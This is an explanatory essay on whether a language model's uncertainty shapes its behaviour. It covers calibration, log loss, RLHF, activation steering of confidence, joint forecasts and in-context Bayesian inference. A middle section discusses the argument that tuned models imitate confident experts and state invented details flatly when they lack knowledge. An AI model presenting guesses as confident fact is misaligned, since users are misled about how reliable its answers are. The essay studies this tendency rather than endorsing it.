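# Can a Predictive Model's Uncertainty Change What the Model Does?

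## What it means for uncertainty to act on a policy

A predictive model learns from data to assign probabilities to what comes next. A weather model, for example, might assign a 70% chance to rain tomorrow. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could follow a given text. The probabilities may be concentrated on one outcome or spread over many, and researchers commonly interpret the spread as the model's uncertainty.

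Researchers have mostly worked on measuring uncertainty. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) describes the traditional role of uncertainty as a "passive, diagnostic metric". An engineer computes a score after the model has finished, and a user consults it to decide how far to trust the output. The survey then covers newer systems in which uncertainty steers the model while it runs. People disagree about whether uncertainty ever does this without a mechanism built for the purpose, partly because they use terms loosely.

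### Terms

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible next outcomes, given its input so far. After "The capital of France is", a language model might assign 0.97 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.03 over everything else. A policy is a rule for choosing what a system does, given its input so far. An example is "take an umbrella if the forecast chance of rain exceeds 50%". A policy can also involve chance, as in "toss a coin and take the umbrella if it lands heads".

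Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish entropy, a property of the whole distribution, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer. If the model samples "Lyon" from the distribution over French capitals above, it has produced a low-confidence answer from a low-entropy distribution.

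Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. This is true whether or not anyone, including the forecaster, acts on the forecasts.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more information could remove, such as a student's doubt about the date of a treaty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, such as the next toss of a fair coin, and reading cannot remove it. The difference matters for action because looking something up helps only with epistemic uncertainty, but it can be hard to apply. Liu and colleagues class the ambiguity of a prompt like "What is the capital of this country?" as aleatoric, since even a perfect model could not resolve it. But a system that can ask the user which country they mean could resolve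 it, so for that system the uncertainty is epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that machine-learning researchers use the two terms for more kinds of quantities than two terms can distinguish.

### A forecast that is also a policy

When a weather model gives a 0.7 probability of rain, a person decides whether to take an umbrella, so the forecast is separate from the policy. A language model computes a distribution over the next token, a decoding procedure picks one token from it and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The resulting text is the system's behavior, so the same distribution is both a forecast of text and, together with the decoding procedure, a policy.

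*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two uses of the same predictive model. A model built from recordings of an expert, such as a driver, can give probabilities for the expert's next action based on the history so far. An observer can use those probabilities to predict what the driver will do, and an engineer can sample an action from them and send it to the steering wheel. The formula is the same in both cases, but the paper shows that good performance in prediction does not guarantee good performance when the model's samples are used as actions.

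Training pulls the distribution towards one use or the other. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to match the distribution of text in its data. Later stages, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reward individual responses. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call the first task distribution estimation and the second response prediction. They illustrate the difference with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that estimates the event should put 0.7 on "heads". A model whose score depends on guessing correctly should put all its probability on "heads", because heads is always the better guess. This second model can still have accurate information about how often tails comes up. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should get it from the model's stated answer, not from the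 token probabilities.

Decision theory explains why the best output matches the honest forecast at one stage but not at another. Bickford Smith and colleagues start with an action and a loss, which is a number for how bad the action turns out to be. If the action is to announce a distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the best action is to announce one's actual beliefs. Pretraining uses this loss, so the best output there is the honest forecast. Under a loss that counts wrong answers, the two differ, as in the coin example.

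*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the shift in two families of models, Llama 2 and OLMo. After RLHF, the models were worse at predicting ordinary text than their base models, and their output distributions were far more concentrated. On text they generated themselves, the RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. These models are now old, but the finding is still a reason not to treat a concentrated output distribution as a sign of knowledge, since RLHF had not taught the models that much more about the world.

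The vocabulary obscures the difference between a system's ignorance and its exploration, either of which can occur without the other. Liu and colleagues use the entropy formula for the uncertainty of a prediction. Researchers in reinforcement learning apply the same formula to the same next-token probabilities and call the result policy entropy, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines as uncertainty in the actions an agent selects. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes a high value as "greater uncertainty or exploration".

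Suppose a model replies "I don't know" with probability 0.95 and gives a single alternative reply with probability 0.05. The entropy over replies is low, about 0.29 bits, even though "I don't know" expresses high uncertainty about the world. Entropy can also be high when a model has several good answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports the entropy of 200 sampled answers to each question. Entropy was expected to be higher where a model lacked knowledge, but on programming problems the larger models had high entropy because they produced many different correct programs.

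Uncertainty acts on a policy when uncertainty about the world changes the distribution over actions. The spread of the outputs alone cannot show whether this happens. This definition assumes that a model has something like a view of the world to be uncertain about, which not everyone accepts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers some support for the assumption. It finds that an inferred belief is a useful description of highly capable models, and that outputs become more predictable from such a belief as capability rises.

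### One distribution, three policies

Suppose a calibrated model assigns probability 0.6 to answer A and 0.4 to answer B on each of many questions of the same kind.

Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B a 40% chance on every question in a set, and A is correct on 60% of them. A system that always picks the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. A system that samples answers A on 60% of the questions and B on 40%, so it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. It loses eight percentage points of accuracy and gains nothing. (Psychologists call this probability matching, and people often do it.) A system that answers only when it is at least 75% confident will abstain on every question, which is the right policy if a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct one gains and abstaining scores zero.

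All three systems use the same calibrated distribution. In a second case, the model is less uncertain but still calibrated, and it assigns a probability of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B.

| Rule | A at 0.6, B at 0.4 | A at 0.8, B at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the likelier answer | Always A; right 60% | Always A; right 80% |
| Sample from the distribution | A on 60%; right 52% | A on 80%; right 68% |
| Answer only at 75% or more | Always abstains | Always A; right 80% |

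Under the first rule, the system does exactly what it did before, even though its accuracy improved, because it would behave the same way at any probability above one half. Under the threshold rule, the system now answers where it previously gave no answer. Under sampling, the uncertainty did change the distribution over actions in a strict sense, but only by changing how often the system gave each of the same two answers. A sampler with only A and B to choose from never hedges, checks a source or declines, however close to even the odds become. Some of the disagreement about whether uncertainty acts on a policy is about whether a change in frequency alone should count.

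### The test

The comparison in the table is also the test for real systems. It involves changing the uncertainty while holding everything else fixed, including the question, the payoffs and the instructions, and seeing whether the action changes. Instructing a model to be cautious may well make it abstain more often, but it may do so by moving the threshold without changing the model's uncertainty.

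Testing whether a model's uncertainty affects its behavior requires intervening on the model, not just observing it. A model may have lower confidence on questions about obscure prizes, and decline more of them, only because it learned that people often decline such questions. Low confidence and abstention would then occur together without either causing the other.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, come closest to the test as stated. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and picked 25 questions it answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it answered correctly with low confidence. They used the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the activations while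 the model worked through other questions, a technique called activation steering. Pushing towards high confidence lowered the abstention rate, and pushing towards low confidence raised it. A further analysis attributed most of this effect to a change in confidence rather than a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

That is causal evidence, but it only partly meets the test's requirement to hold the rest fixed. Kumaran and colleagues ranked questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its probability of abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was therefore already higher in the low-confidence set (0.27) than in the high-confidence set (0.12), so the direction may represent an inclination to abstain as well as any uncertainty. The change in confidence they measured also includes probability moving out of the abstention option, which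 is very close to the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Closed models do not allow this kind of intervention. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a weaker test for them that needs only their outputs. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, and in a separate conversation ask it to choose an action for the same patient. The stated belief is "action-guiding" if, as the probability of disease rises, the choices shift towards actions that are worth more when the disease is present. They add a second condition: once the belief is known, the action should give no further information about the patient's true state. If it does, the model had information that its stated belief left out. Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test, since a model can act faithfully on badly mistaken probabilities or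 state excellent ones that have no bearing on its choices.

### Four routes from uncertainty to action

Uncertainty could reach a model's behaviour by way of its text, its internal state, the software around it or its training.

In any system that samples, uncertainty can affect later output through the text itself. Suppose the model splits its probability 0.6/0.4 between tokens A and B, and samples B. B then becomes part of the context, and every later distribution depends on it. A close call at one token can therefore change the next thousand tokens, and a second run may go the other way. Explicit doubt can also affect what follows, since writing a sentence such as "this figure may be wrong" can make a later check more likely. Whether the model should treat its own sampled words as evidence about the world is a separate problem, which Ortega and colleagues studied.

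A language model's internal state can affect its output without being stated in the text. As the model processes a prompt, its activations may encode how reliable an answer is, and later layers may use that information to produce a reply or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues found more information about confidence in the activations than in either the answer probabilities or the model's verbal rating. The weights don't change during this process, and the internal state lasts no longer than the episode.

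Uncertainty's effect on a policy is easiest to inspect when it comes through a rule outside the model. In *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025), a program computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and samples more trial continuations when the entropy is high. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar method for writing code, UnCert-CoT, which measures uncertainty at points such as the start of a new line and switches on step-by-step reasoning when the uncertainty passes a threshold. In both cases, the model and program together act on uncertainty. Without the program, the model would have the same probabilities and generate text as usual.

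Uncertainty can also act over a longer timescale, when developers measure it during training and use it to shape the updates to the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Uncertainty-Sensitive Tuning, which teaches a model to abstain where its uncertainty is high and then restores its general abilities. The resulting policy persists after the measuring stops, but uncertainty may no longer affect what the finished model does. Training may have linked the model's internal uncertainty to abstention, in which case the model will also abstain on unfamiliar questions that leave it unsure. Or training may have taught the model a list of topics to avoid. Both would produce similar behavior on the training questions, so distinguishing them requires changing the uncertainty itself and checking whether the model's abstentions change.

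### Three positions

The first position is that a model's probabilities only describe how spread out its outputs are, and nothing in the model uses that spread to select an action. The second is that a model trained on human behaviour already acts on its uncertainty, because it learned when to hedge, ask questions or decline from people who did so when they were unsure. The third is that uncertainty affects a model's actions only through a decision rule, which supplies the payoffs or thresholds that a forecast lacks.

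## The case that uncertainty only describes the outputs

### What log loss rewards

Anyone who thinks that a language model's probabilities merely describe its outputs can start with pretraining. At each step the model incurs log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context the possible next tokens have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model states q₁, q₂ and so on. Its expected loss is

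−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The term −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the true distribution, which the model cannot change. The term Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true distribution and is never negative. The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1. The negative of the KL divergence, Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), is therefore at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence is zero only if qᵢ = pᵢ for every token, so the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true conditional distribution. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the average loss per toss is 0.88 bits for a forecast of 0.7, 1 bit for 0.5, and 1.10 bits for 0.9.

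Log loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct next word. If that probability is 10%, the model loses 3.3 bits whether the word is part of an insulin dose or an adjective in a restaurant review. The model also gains nothing by seeking more information, because the documents are fixed and its predictions don't change which word comes next. Log loss has no term for the value of checking, as when a nurse who doubts a dose calls a pharmacist.

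All this is true of the loss. It does not follow that it is true of the trained model. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe a line of research that treats the model as a distinct object from the process that trained it, so the model need not share the character of its training objective. The true distribution p also contains more than the argument suggests. Wagner and Abend treat a text as the work of a writer who has beliefs b and some rule f for turning beliefs into words. The probability that the writer gives answer y is then

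Σ p(f | context) × p(f(b) = y),

summed over the rules the writer might be using. Take a web page where people guess the next toss of the 70% coin. If 80% of them always guess heads and the other 20% guess heads seven times in ten, "heads" makes up 94% of the guesses, and 0.94 is the forecast with the lowest log loss.

So the distribution that the model learns to match already contains people's decision rules and the effects of the payoffs that shaped them. Log loss adds no decision rule of its own, but it doesn't remove the ones in the data either. The argument better supports a different objection, that a hedge in the training text expresses the writer's uncertainty rather than the model's. A doctor writes "possibly" because the doctor is unsure, but a model that learns to write "possibly" in the same place may have much better or much worse information about the case.

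### Calibration without use

A forecaster can be calibrated without ever acting on a forecast, and calibration is an easy standard to meet. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that over a hundred days a second forecaster announces 90% on 30 days, 27 of which are wet, and about 4% on the other 70, 3 of which are wet. The second forecaster is calibrated too. A resident who takes an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not will be caught in the rain on 30 of those days if she follows the first forecaster, and on 3 if she follows the second.

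*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration in a way that shows this weakness. A model is calibrated if the inputs can be grouped so that its forecast for each input equals the average true probability in that input's group. If all the inputs are put in one group, a model that always forecasts the base rate is calibrated. In the paper's example, a model gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. That forecast is calibrated whether the coin is fair or the model can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases.

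Calibration makes a decision rule reliable for anyone who already has one, but it doesn't show whether the model has a rule of its own. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs someone $1 in inconvenience and getting wet costs her $5. She should carry one when the chance of rain exceeds 20%, and if the forecasts are calibrated, her average loss will match the one she calculates from them. But if it rains on 40% of the days forecast at 10%, the same rule leaves her without an umbrella on days when she should have one.

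### Probabilities of words and probabilities of events

Calibration also assumes that someone has decided what the probabilities describe. Wagner and Abend's position paper gives several reasons why token probabilities differ from event probabilities. A pretrained model's token probabilities reflect what people write, and people leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of yellow bananas.

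If the writer has to predict an outcome they did not see, the word probabilities match the event probabilities only if the writer's estimate is correct and the writer picks answers at random in proportion to that estimate. A writer who wants to be accurate has no reason to pick answers this way.

Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to models tuned to answer questions. Suppose one model answers a question about someone's birth date with a bare date, and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If both aim at accuracy and neither has a better candidate, both should always produce that date. Each model then generates the date with probability close to 1, even if the date is unlikely to be correct. Researchers often report that tuned models are overconfident, meaning that their output probabilities exceed the rate at which the outputs are correct. Wagner and Abend call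 this a category error, because the two numbers were never supposed to match.

They also take the reported overconfidence as evidence for their framework, but this evidence is weak because other explanations would predict overconfidence too. For example, the model may simply have learned to sound sure. Johnson and colleagues cite several works for the claim that calibration tends to emerge in models with enough capacity. Word probabilities may therefore track events in some settings, though no general principle guarantees it.

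Wagner and Abend call their remedy, the stated probability, second-order prediction. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they cite work that finds them better than estimates from token probabilities. They call second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method" in the abstract listed by ICML, a major machine-learning conference, where the paper's title begins with *Position*. In the May 2026 preprint, they call it "a theoretically sound method" and make an exception for a separate probability estimator with dedicated training. The weaker wording is easier to defend because the exception contradicts "only".

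The paper gives the descriptive view only limited support. If the spread of a tuned model's tokens is not its uncertainty about the world, then showing that the spread doesn't select actions does little to show whether the uncertainty does. Also, once the model has written down a probability, that text can affect what it does next.

### One toss or many

A forecast of a single outcome leaves out information that many decisions need. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) show this in *From Predictions to Decisions* with two agents who face the same coin. The first is certain that the chance of heads is 2/3. The second believes that the coin lands the same way every time, and gives all heads a probability of 2/3 and all tails a probability of 1/3. Both give tails on the next toss a probability of 1/3, but the first gives n tails in a row a probability of (1/3)ⁿ, while the second gives it 1/3 however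 long the run.

| Forecast | Settled agent | Unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tails on the next toss | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two tails in a row | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Five tails in a row | 1/243 | 1/3 |
| Tails again, after one tails | 1/3 | 1 |

The last row follows from the others. The probability of a second tails after a first is the probability of two in a row divided by the probability of one, which is 1/3 for the settled agent and 1 for the unsure agent. So only the unsure agent can learn by tossing. Suppose each agent calls ten tosses and earns $1 for each correct call. The settled agent calls heads every time and expects to earn $6.67. The unsure agent calls heads on the first toss, then calls whatever came up, and expects to earn $9.67. The agents make the same first forecast and first call, but follow different policies after that.

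Wen and colleagues also describe a case in which the agent has to choose whether to learn. The agent faces K slot machines. All but one pay out half the time, at random. The last machine either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The single-step forecast is 50% for every machine, so an agent that uses only single-step forecasts has no reason to prefer any of them. The best policy is to try the last machine first, stay if it pays and switch to another if it doesn't. Over 100 plays at $1 per payout, this earns $74.75 on average, compared with $50 for staying on one of the random machines.

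The same point holds when time plays no part. In another of their examples, a service recommends two of four films to a user of unknown type and wants the user to enjoy at least one. Two safe films each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random user. The other two appeal to opposite types of user. Each is nearly certain to please one type and bore the other, so it has a 50% chance of pleasing a random user. Ranking the films individually selects the safe pair, and more than 10% of users like neither film, whereas almost every user would like at least one of the divisive pair.

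Wen and colleagues then bound how much expected reward an agent can lose by using a poor joint forecast. The ideal joint forecast for a set of outcomes is the posterior predictive, which averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability given the data. Let d be the expected KL divergence between this ideal and the agent's joint forecast, measured with natural logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its own forecast, then its expected reward is within √(2d) of the best achievable. If d is 0.005, the expected loss is at most 0.1. If d is 0.5 or more, the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, the full range of the rewards.

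In the coin example, the guarantee can disappear with a second toss. Suppose the unsure agent's beliefs are correct given the evidence. The settled agent's divergence is then exactly zero for one toss, so its decisions about a single toss are as good as possible. For two tosses the divergence is 0.64, and the bound no longer rules out even the largest possible loss.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove a more general pair of results in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. In at least one decision problem, a network with small single-step log loss chooses no better than a random guesser, whereas a small joint log loss gives near-optimal reward in any decision problem. They also built an "epinet", a small network that attaches to an existing one to improve its joint forecasts. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, adding the epinet hardly changed the quality of the forecasts for single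 images but made the joint forecasts better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks. A benchmark that scores one image at a time would have shown almost none of this improvement.

However, the argument as it stands fails as an objection to language models, because a sequence model does define joint forecasts. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A model whose forecast of tails rises from 1/3 to nearly 1 after one "tails" behaves like the unsure agent, while one whose forecast stays at 1/3 behaves like the settled agent. Since the log of a product is a sum of logs, adding up the log loss on each token gives the joint log loss of the whole document. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for behaving like the settled agent wherever the training data contain sequences like the unsure agent's coin.

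Wen and colleagues prove a related result about systems that update their parameters as data arrive. Such a system can keep making near-ideal single-step forecasts only if its parameters retain almost all the information in the past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes.

The accuracy of a given model's joint forecasts has to be tested empirically. Coin tosses are an easy case because a text can list many of them. Documents less often contain two independent answers to the same question, one after the other. Johnson and colleagues use such pairs to distinguish ignorance from chance. They train a model on pairs of answers to each question, giving it one answer while it predicts the other. Having one answer doesn't help a model that already predicts the true distribution of answers, so any improvement shows that the model was missing information.

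They turn this into a formula. Let p(y) be the probability the model gives to answer y, and p(y | y) the probability it gives to y after seeing y as the other answer. The estimated variance of the true probability around the model's forecast is

p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)).

For a coin that is certain to be fair, the model's p(heads) stays at 0.5 after it is given the result of another flip, so the estimated variance is 0. For a coin that always lands on the same side, with either side equally likely, a result of heads raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the estimated variance is 0.25. The square root of that variance, 0.5, is correct because the true probability is either 0 or 1, and both are 0.5 away from the model's initial estimate. Johnson and colleagues prove that these variance estimates are right on average for any model whose forecasts of pairs are calibrated, which calibration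 on single answers does not guarantee.

In one test, the researchers trained networks on images that more than fifty people had labelled, so the true spread of opinion on each image was known. The best pair-trained network estimated its own forecast error with an error of 0.009, compared with 0.039 for an ensemble of eight networks, the best existing method they tried. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the centre of the images and adding classes. The actual squared error of the ensemble's forecasts nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.148, while its estimate of that error stayed at 0.014. The networks in the ensemble made similar mistakes, so their agreement did not show that they were accurate.

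In a second test, using language, Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than later ones. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. It assigned the statement "That's the number six" about 3.5 times as much probability when its input already included the same statement as the other answer. Dividing the earlier probability by the later one gives a confidence of 0.29. Across many samples, the rate of false statements was usually at or below the limit implied by this confidence score. In rare cases the score was far too high, typically because the sampled statement was malformed.

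These results come from small models with special training data, so they are weak evidence about what a large chatbot can do. They refute the general claim that a predictive model cannot represent the difference between a fair coin and one whose bias is unknown, but they do not show that the difference affects what a model does. The bound on decision loss does not show this either, because it assumes an agent that already picks the best action by its own forecast.

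### An expert who is never confused

The blogger nostalgebraist's *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues that a model could represent its own ignorance and still never show it, if its training gave it only confident people to imitate. Suppose a Princeton physics professor names the leading simulation method in an obscure field. A reader who has never heard of the method can still predict that the professor will not stop a paragraph later to report that Wikipedia says otherwise, because a leading expert would have checked already. A language model trained on many such texts learns to treat each claim as information about the world that helps predict the rest of the document.

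Developers then tune the model to give high-quality answers. According to nostalgebraist, this amounts to asking for the text that an ideal expert would write, one who always has the expertise the question requires. Such an expert would have no reason to write "I notice that I am confused", since noticing confusion means having been confused. When the model lacks the knowledge, it still writes like the expert, and it treats the details it invents as an expert's testimony.

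The most concrete mechanism for the descriptive view involves a model that can predict that a biographer would state a birth date flatly, but not which date. The lowest-loss forecast then spreads probability over many dates, all stated in the same flat tone. Someone who samples the model twenty times will see the uncertainty in the variety of dates, while someone who reads one answer will see only a confident claim.

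Johnson and colleagues reproduced the problem with actions instead of words. They trained a model to imitate experts who cross a grid with a frozen lake. One patch of the ice is unsafe, and its location changes between episodes. The experts always know where it is and take a shortcut around it, but the model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would teach the model to cross at random when the patch is hidden, because no expert in the data behaved like someone who couldn't see it. The researchers therefore trained the model on pairs of expert routes and rejected any route whose confidence score differed from 1 by more than 0.05. The resulting system still took the shortcut when it could see the patch, but went around the lake when it couldn't.

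Uncertainty changed the policy there only because the researchers had written the filter. The model could already generate the safe route, but without the filter it would have kept sampling unsafe ones.

As nostalgebraist acknowledges, the argument from imitation describes only what happens by default, when nothing in later training discourages false confidence. Developers can train against false confidence, for instance with another round of tuning that encourages caution on the questions the model got wrong. This takes more work than ordinary tuning because annotators have to find out what the model knows, as well as what is true, to decide where it should say "I don't know."

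A commenter on the post also points to a transcript from o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Partway through a mathematics problem, the model begins a sentence that needs a fact it has not yet derived, then abandons the sentence and works the fact out. One transcript is little evidence of how often this happens, but a model imitating a polished expert should not do it at all. Training that rewards correct final answers would easily explain the behaviour, because reasoning that stops to repair a gap reaches more of them. The argument therefore applies less well to a model that developers have rewarded for working problems through than to one that has learned only from finished text.

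### The missing loop between acting and perceiving

Some cognitive scientists see a deeper difference between language models and agents that act on uncertainty. They work with active inference, a theory that living things reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense, both by revising their predictions and by acting on the world. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes this formally. An agent selects policies for their pragmatic value, which is progress towards outcomes it prefers, and for their epistemic value, which is the reduction of uncertainty. Such an agent will look behind a bush partly because it doesn't know what is there. The rule that selects its actions includes a term for uncertainty, while pretraining has no such term.

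Pezzulo and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, use the theory to criticise generative AI. The generative models of living organisms have to control the sensory consequences of action, and organisms can test those models by intervening on their surroundings. Pezzulo and colleagues call the models that generative AI systems learn "passive" and argue that active testing is essential to genuine understanding. On this account, a language model's uncertainty has no function, because the model never had to find anything out to survive.

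Kulveit and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this argument, agree that language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. Developers trained a new generation perhaps once a year, and what the previous generation had done in use mostly did not feed back into training. But they consider passivity a matter of degree. Models already act on the world when people carry out plans a model wrote, when other software takes a model's text as input, and when that text ends up on web pages that later models will read.

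Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close by one of three routes, from slowest to fastest. A model's published outputs could enter its successor's training data. Developers could fine-tune later versions of the same model on its conversations with users. Or the model could learn continuously, updating its weights based on its outputs and users' responses. They predicted that closing the loop would make models more agentic without any deliberate effort, as the models learned to change the world to fit their predictions.

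Within a single task, agents can now act and observe the results, so Pezzulo and colleagues' description of a system that cannot intervene no longer fits. An agent that is unsure whether a function works can run it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes code, runs it and sees whether it fails, or that deletes a file and can no longer open it.

The feedback loop through training is less complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that feedback reaches the model mostly as text in its context. It reaches the weights only if developers use records of the agent's work for further training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools does this, and Wagner and Abend describe the practice as increasingly popular. Otherwise, what the agent learned by acting is lost when the context ends. Unlike an animal, a model also cannot die or injure itself through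 a bad action in any meaningful sense. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, nobody appears to have tested whether acting on the world changes the model's internal representations.

Unlike a pretrained model completing a document, an agent with tools can reduce its uncertainty. This partly closes the loop and removes one argument for the descriptive view, but it does not settle whether uncertainty determines when the agent uses its tools. A coding agent that runs the tests after every edit will catch many of its errors, but it would run them just as often if it were certain the code was right.

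## The case that a model trained on behaviour already acts on its uncertainty

Programmers test their code more after a change they are unsure of, and a model that predicts their work well has to predict this too. The second position starts from examples like this. Its best argument, which does not rely on copying people's habits, is that a model trained on many different tasks must work out which task it is facing to predict well. If its outputs are actions, doubt about the task will spread its choices over several actions, and the spread will shrink as results come in. On this account, uncertainty changes what the model does without anyone having written a rule for it.

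### From evidence to forecast

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin and starts tossing it. Before the first toss, each kind has a probability of 0.5.

The first toss comes up heads. To update, we multiply each hypothesis's probability by the probability of heads under that hypothesis, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. We then divide both by their total so that they sum to one. The results, 0.8 and 0.2, are the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after seeing the evidence. A second heads moves the posterior to 0.94 and 0.06.

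The posterior is about the coin. A forecast of the next toss takes one more step, which is to average the two hypotheses' forecasts, weighting each by its posterior probability. After one heads this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This average is the posterior predictive, and its general form is

P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past),

where θ stands for a hypothesis and the sum runs over all of them.

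*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the formula adapts, although it looks like a fixed average, because every observation changes the weights. The predicted probability of heads starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.68 after one heads. A second heads raises it to 0.76, while a tails returns it to 0.5. A long run of heads raises it to a limit of 0.8. By then the epistemic uncertainty about which coin is being tossed is gone, and only the aleatoric uncertainty of the toss remains.

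### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

A model can learn to make this forecast without anyone telling it about coins or Bayes' rule. Suppose the training data contains only the tosses from 2,000 sequences, half from each kind of coin. About 1,000 sequences begin with heads, 800 from the first kind of coin and 200 from the second. The next toss is also heads in 640 of the 800 and 40 of the 200, or 680 of the 1,000. Log loss is lowest when a forecast equals the true frequency, so the best forecast is 0.68, the same number the Bayesian calculation gave.

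Ortega and colleagues prove the general result. Each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen hypothesis that the model can't see, and the model is scored on its forecasts of the sequence. Since the score depends on the sequence and not on the hypothesis, the forecaster with the lowest expected loss is Bayesian: it averages over the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability given the sequence so far. This kind of training is called meta-learning, because the model learns from many tasks how to learn a new one. Its weights stay fixed when it sees a new coin, and it stores what it learns about that coin in its memory of the sequence.

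The same paper illustrates the result with a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its memory after each. The researchers trained it on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses, each from a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the ideal forecast of heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). An ideal forecaster therefore needs to remember only two counts, and heads followed by tails leaves it in the same state as tails followed by heads. When the researchers plotted the trained network's memory in two dimensions, they got nearly the same grid of states as the ideal forecaster's.

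The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal forecaster and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Several of the same researchers tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), using problems small enough to have exact answers. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks with log loss and found the networks' forecasts virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones.

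They also examined how the networks did it by fitting a function that translated the Bayesian forecaster's internal state, such as its running counts, into the network's internal state, and then reading off the network's forecast from that state. They did the same in the other direction. Each system could approximately reproduce the other's outputs from the translated state. The match between the internal states is weaker evidence, since untrained networks often matched about as well.

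### Documents as tasks

Like the bags of coins, the documents used to train a language model have hidden properties, and these persist from sentence to sentence. A reader who knows whether a text is a biography, a recipe or a legal contract can predict the rest of it better. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 ranked "Polish" first. According to the paper, the examples raise the posterior probability of one hidden concept, biographies that move from a name to a nationality, and the model's prediction then comes mostly from that concept.

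The mathematics is the same as for the coins. Suppose each example is three times as probable under the right concept as under a rival. Five examples then multiply the odds against the rival by 3⁵, or 243, so the rival soon contributes almost nothing to the forecast.

A prompt made of examples, however, is unlike most real documents. Real biographies go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but seldom straight on to another person's name, so each join between examples adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes optimal as the examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the joins take away. They assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt was among those in training.

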